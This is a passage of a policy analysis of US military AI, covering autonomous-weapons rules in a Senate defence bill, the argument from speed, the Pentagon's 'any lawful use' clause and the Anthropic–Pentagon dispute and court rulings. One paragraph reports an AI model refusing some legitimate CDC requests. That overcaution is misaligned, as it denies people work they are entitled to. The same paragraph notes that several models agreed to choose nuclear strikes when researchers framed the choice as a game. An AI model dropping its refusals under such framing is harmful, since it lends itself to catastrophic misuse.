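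The department is already reorganising its forces. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered it to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery and missile units, among other systems, to field them by fiscal 2028. Programmes like these tend to create contracts and career paths that make later restrictions harder to impose.

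### Putting a floor in statute

Congress could stop the Pentagon from deleting the human-judgment standard by writing it into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, had promoted the idea. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

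"Ensure personnel exercise" is stronger than the directive's main rule, under which engineers need only design a weapon that allows judgment. The committee also added requirements that an inspector could check:

- operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets;
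- the department keeps a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The requirement to keep records may matter more than the wording on judgment. After a bad strike, investigators could use the records to find out why the system selected the target, instead of relying on what officers remember or choose to tell them. In September the UN group removed "traceability" from its text, so a US Senate committee has proposed a stricter rule on this point for American forces than governments could agree on in Geneva.

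The committee would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The text directs the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it does not oppose autonomy itself. The office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

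The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sets two appropriate levels of human judgment, Level 1 for weapons whose malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life and Level 2 for those whose malfunction would pose moderate to high risk. It does not explain how much judgment each level requires. Because it prohibits the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", the strictness of the ban depends on how the Pentagon interprets "appropriate".

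The bill's exception for automatic missile defence is broader than the directive's. Both exempt these systems from senior review, but the directive still requires the systems' engineers to allow for human judgment. The bill also exempts them from the general policy and from the duty to ensure human judgment, so only the prohibitions apply to them. It omits the directive's condition that the weapon be for local defence.

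Another exception covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors, which would include a loitering munition that has lost its radio link. The defence secretary may allow such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifying the congressional defence committees. Any one committee could block it by objecting within 30 days. This is a sensible way to handle jamming, because it requires a comparison with supervised weapons and gives someone outside the Pentagon a veto.

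The wording leaves it unclear whether decision support software such as Maven would need review. The reviews would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems to include Maven, but the text exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could use that exemption to argue that Maven needs no review.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the June memorandum by preventing the removal of people from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the phrase has never required a person to approve each attack. A statute would keep the phrase in force whatever the revised directive contained, but the Pentagon could still decide that very little judgment is appropriate in a fast battle.

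The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress has since urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final version. The House and Senate were still negotiating the bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending.

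If the negotiators drop the AI provisions, supporters will have another chance soon. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. *Defense Readout* (2026), by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, names Reed as next in line to chair the committee that approved the text. The president could still veto a bill.

### Britain and China

British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", and like the American standard it varies with the situation. In June 2026, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentioned a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. One sentence on a Russian news site is not enough to establish a change of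 policy. The existing wording might already allow AI to choose targets, if an officer's approval of the chosen target counts as involvement. Britain's ASGARD tests and its argument in Geneva that human mechanisms are only one kind of control suggest that it wants to keep that option.

China's public statements are more restrictive than American officials' warnings about competitors might suggest. Its 2021 position paper on military AI called for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life and for people to remain ultimately responsible. But China's 2022 definition of "unacceptable" weapons is so narrow that its army could automate a great deal without contradicting those statements. The June memorandum accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without naming a country or giving an example.

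### The argument from speed

The targeting doctrine's sentence about completely autonomous systems contains most of an argument that defence officials have made for years. In full, it has three premises:

1. Attacks will arrive faster than people can decide how to respond.
2. Rivals will automate their own decisions.
3. A force that waits for human decisions will therefore lose fights it could have won, and more of its people will die.

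It follows that limits on automation cost lives.

The first premise is plainly true of missile defence. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile reaches the ship in about 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 31 seconds at 900 metres per second. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, one after another, the officer can approve nine against the slower missiles and three against the faster ones, even if the interceptors need no time to reach their targets. Some missiles in a salvo of twelve would therefore get through. The crew can avoid this only by deciding beforehand to let the system fire by itself.

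However, the directive already exempts such defences from senior review. The Coons–Reed bill exempts them more fully, and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not affect a gun that shoots at missiles. The strongest argument from speed therefore does not justify loosening the directive.

Even in missile defense, a faster decision is not always safer. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and soon afterward another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Barring the batteries from firing automatically when there were few enemy missiles might have saved lives on the side that was supposed to benefit from speed.

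The premise is much weaker for attacks on the ground. Suppose a rocket launcher has just fired and will soon drive away. Locating it takes 20 seconds, approval takes 10, and a shell takes 60 to arrive. Removing approval cuts the total from 90 seconds to 80. Those 10 seconds will sometimes matter, but most of the delay comes from the shell's flight, which software cannot shorten. A commander can also save time without automation by authorizing a junior officer to approve certain targets.

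The argument from speed hardly applies to a planned strike on a building. A Tomahawk missile needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, so ten more minutes of checking would make little difference to when it arrives. Surprise may require hitting a thousand targets on the same morning, but staff can check the list for weeks beforehand and then launch everything within an hour. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, wrote of Minab that people had neglected a database and others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal".

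The targets that move too fast for human decisions are nearly always missiles, shells and drones, and rarely soldiers on foot or lorries on a road. An attack by a large drone swarm would strengthen the case for weapons that automatically shoot down drones, but would not by itself justify weapons that automatically hunt enemy infantry. A jammed radio link is a better reason for autonomy in offensive weapons, but that argument concerns communication rather than speed, and an army could address it by tightly limiting where and for how long a weapon operates on its own.

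The second premise is plausible, but it leaves out the effect of American plans on rivals' plans. Chinese planners who read that the United States may adopt completely autonomous systems because of its adversaries' progress in AI can use the same reasoning to justify adopting their own. If each side automates because it expects the other to, both end up with less time to think and neither gains an advantage. An agreement would in principle help both, but neither could verify that the other had kept a person in the loop. This is the strongest point in favour of the argument from speed, because a promise that nobody can check may put the honest side at a disadvantage.

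A country facing automated attacks needs a faster defence, but it does not necessarily need to automate its own attacks. It could let its ships and bases defend themselves automatically, keep human approval for strikes on enemy territory, and lose little even if its rival launched strikes without human approval.

The third premise does not specify whose lives are at stake. A limit might lead to the deaths of soldiers who needed quick support but save civilians whom a hurried staff would have misidentified. The American government argued in a 2018 paper that automation can also protect civilians, because automated target identification can make strikes more accurate. If so, a slower strike with the same software would have the same benefit and leave time to check the software's output. Proving that human approval causes more deaths than it prevents would require counting the deaths of both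 soldiers and civilians, with and without the delay, for the same kind of attack.

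## What "any lawful use" permits

American forces buy much of their AI from private companies, so contracts can also limit how they use it. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier can keep its own limits only if the Pentagon agrees to them. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes the memorandum's reasoning that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

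Supporters of the clause think legality is the only limit a supplier should ask for, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians and Congress can forbid more. Whether that limit is enough depends on which of at least three meanings of "lawful" applies.

### Three meanings of "lawful"

A use can be lawful because IHL does not prohibit it. IHL has no rules specifically about AI, so the legality of an attack depends mainly on the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Legality can differ between allies who use the same model. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, so the protocol's rules bind American forces only where they match customary law.

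A use can also be lawful because *domestic law permits it*. This matters most for surveillance, since IHL has little to do with a government watching its own citizens in peacetime. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. The government can buy these without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argues that this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

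Finally, officials may call a use lawful because the department's own lawyers and directives approve it. If "lawful" includes compliance with Directive 3000.09, the clause is currently stricter than the law alone. But the Pentagon, as the customer, could then loosen the limits on its own use by rewriting the directive, without renegotiating the contract.

The customer is also the first to judge whether a particular use was lawful, and its judgement is often final. The American government has not accepted responsibility for the strike on the school in Minab, despite the UN mission's findings. A supplier that suspected its model had contributed to an unlawful strike could not see the classified evidence, and American courts rarely review strikes.

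### Fully autonomous weapons as a test

No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so domestic law adds little to IHL here. The table shows how IHL, the directive and Anthropic's terms apply to five uses. Anthropic wanted to exclude weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. The last column assumes that Anthropic's model, Claude, would select the targets.

| Use | IHL | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's exclusion |
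|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions search an empty desert for army lorries | Permitted | Senior review | Forbidden |
| The same munitions search a busy town, and often confuse buses with army lorries | Forbidden | Should fail the review | Forbidden |
| Munitions search an isolated trench for soldiers | Disputed, mainly over surrender | Senior review | Forbidden |
| A supervised ship's gun fires automatically at missiles | Normally permitted | Exempt from senior review | Unclear, because the crew can intervene |
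| A model ranks targets, and an officer approves each in 20 seconds | Depends on whether anyone verified the target | Does not apply | Permitted |

"Any lawful use" therefore rules out the search of the town, where the user knows that the software often fails. But it permits the search of the desert and may permit the search of the trench, both of which Anthropic wanted to exclude. Neither the clause nor Anthropic's exclusion stops an officer from approving a list of targets too quickly to check them.

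The law also leaves considerable room for unreliable software. If a munition mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for an army lorry, it has about a 2% chance of attacking at least one on a road used by four civilian lorries. If it mistakes one in 20, the chance is about 19%. IHL does not set an error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. A commander's lawyers would have to weigh the 19% risk against the target's value and the available alternatives, and careful lawyers might disagree.

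### Anthropic's two exclusions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

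That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national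 security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei's public statement of 26 February gives different reasons for the two exclusions. He describes mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, a moral and political objection. He objects to fully autonomous weapons on technological grounds, writing that present models are "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He adds that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

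The exclusion on weapons is therefore closer to a manufacturer's safety limit than to an absolute red line. Amodei did not publish an error rate or a test that a model would have to meet before he lifted the limit. Anthropic could have relaxed it after its next model or kept it indefinitely, and the Pentagon had no agreed way to prove that it was out of date.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may rule out a use in advance.

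On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

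### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The table draws on Lin's order and on the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

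| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Hostile motive required? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures she was reviewing had been taken. The government had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a "backdoor" after delivery. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company, in violation of its right to free speech. But she wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a company that argues publicly for limits on military AI, but does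 not oblige the Pentagon to accept them.

The D.C. Circuit based its decision on the word "manipulate" in a statute covering the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

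Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority's reading is broad. The National Law Review points out that it could reach any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer for not paying.

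Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates to Claude. That is hard to reconcile with evidence in the California case, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

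The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

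Meanwhile, the White House has continued to work with Anthropic. On 3 December, officials met the company and five other firms to discuss a voluntary AI safety accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Whether a supplier could detect a breach

A supplier would probably not know if the military broke its terms on a classified network. Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for national security agencies, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring system cannot block anything.

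Anthropic might still hear about a breach from a journalist, a whistleblower or another contractor, but asking questions is risky. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a sign of Anthropic's "hostile posture" in the memorandum that justified the designation.

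Even complete records of the prompts might not show whether a person approved an attack. A request to rank 50 vehicles by military value looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or a program will pass it straight to a drone, so an investigator would also need the drone's records. The Pentagon could give both sets of records to a cleared inspector outside the chain of command, who could check compliance without revealing secrets to the supplier. The risk scores that Claude Gov already records would help the inspector decide where to look first.

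A supplier could instead train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, which would work even where nobody monitors its use. Refusals are imperfect, since several models have agreed to choose nuclear strikes once researchers presented the choice as a game. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

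After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training a model to refuse also carries legal risk. The supplier cannot enforce a limit that exists only in the contract, but building that limit into the model may now count as manipulation. The ruling does not make built-in limits illegal, but it gives companies that want defence contracts a strong reason to avoid them, or at least to get the Pentagon's agreement first.

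### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. It accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards. Rosen reports that these include running the models only in the cloud and placing security-cleared OpenAI engineers inside the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's principles of 8 July, which rule out three uses of its models under these contracts: mass surveillance inside the United States, any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and "high-stakes automated decisions".

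On paper, OpenAI's exclusions go further than Anthropic's two, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them but punished Anthropic for asking for its own. Perhaps OpenAI's exclusions apply only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires a human decision. In that case they would add little to "any lawful use", and a new directive could weaken them. Rosen noted in March that the contract was not public, so its full scope remained uncertain. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", but OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost.

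The wording of the exclusions also leaves some cases unclear. A model that steers a drone to its target surely "directs" it, but it is less clear whether a model that only writes the drone's target list does. A decision may no longer count as "automated" if an officer approves each item on that list in 20 seconds. Cloud-only use is a more concrete limit, because a munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. It would not stop the military from using a cloud model to direct drones that are still connected. The embedded engineers might notice this, but secrecy rules could prevent them from reporting it to outsiders.

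A company can easily withdraw a limit it has set for itself. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on an early version of Maven. It removed that pledge from its principles in February 2025.

By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January memorandum applies to all three suppliers, so any new contract with Google or xAI should contain the "any lawful use" clause. If that contract lacks exceptions like OpenAI's, the clause would let the Pentagon use the model in any autonomous weapon that its lawyers approved.

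Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of people outside the United States, a practice that has long worried American allies.

### Who should set the limit

Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander also needs to know before a battle what the software will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to uncertainty about this. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a headquarters that combined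 their products would have to obey all ten lists.

Michael's testimony is one piece of evidence for the claimed veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits. No army could rely on making such a call during a missile attack. But Anthropic was offering to relax a restriction, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operational decisions.

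Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He defends the limit on weapons on the grounds that Anthropic knows how its models fail. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he said that the proposed guardrails came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

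The crane comparison supports a warning better than a prohibition. A builder who ignores the maximum load takes responsibility for the result, and the Pentagon could do the same if it ignored Anthropic's advice. The Pentagon also tests each Claude model before using it, so it does not have to rely on the company's assessment. A written warning would still have some legal force. A commander who used a model to select targets after its maker had called it unfit for that purpose would find it hard to claim he had taken every feasible precaution. A supplier could therefore sign the "any lawful use" clause and still narrow what counts as lawful by putting its doubts in writing.

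Trials could settle much of the dispute about reliability. The Pentagon and Anthropic could agree on a set of realistic scenarios, a maximum error rate and a date for repeating the test with newer models. The limit would lapse when a model passed, as Amodei's reasoning implies it should. Anthropic offered joint research of this kind, but he writes that the department did not accept.

Trials cannot settle the dispute about surveillance. A company has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. It can refuse to sell its product for a purpose it finds wrong, as any business can, and both sides seem to accept this. Hegseth said he could turn to other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to one. But one company's refusal does not prevent the surveillance if a competitor agrees to help.

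Rosen concludes that the dispute reveals a gap in the law and that contracts are no substitute for proper rules. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". A statute would address Hegseth's complaint, because elected representatives would have set the limit, and it would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. It would also narrow what existing contracts permit, since a use that Congress has banned is no longer a "lawful use".

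The statute would have to be more specific than the bills now in Congress, which rely on "appropriate" human judgment and let the Pentagon decide what that means. Its main advantage over a contract would be easier enforcement, because the armed services committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can demand classified records that no supplier is allowed to see.
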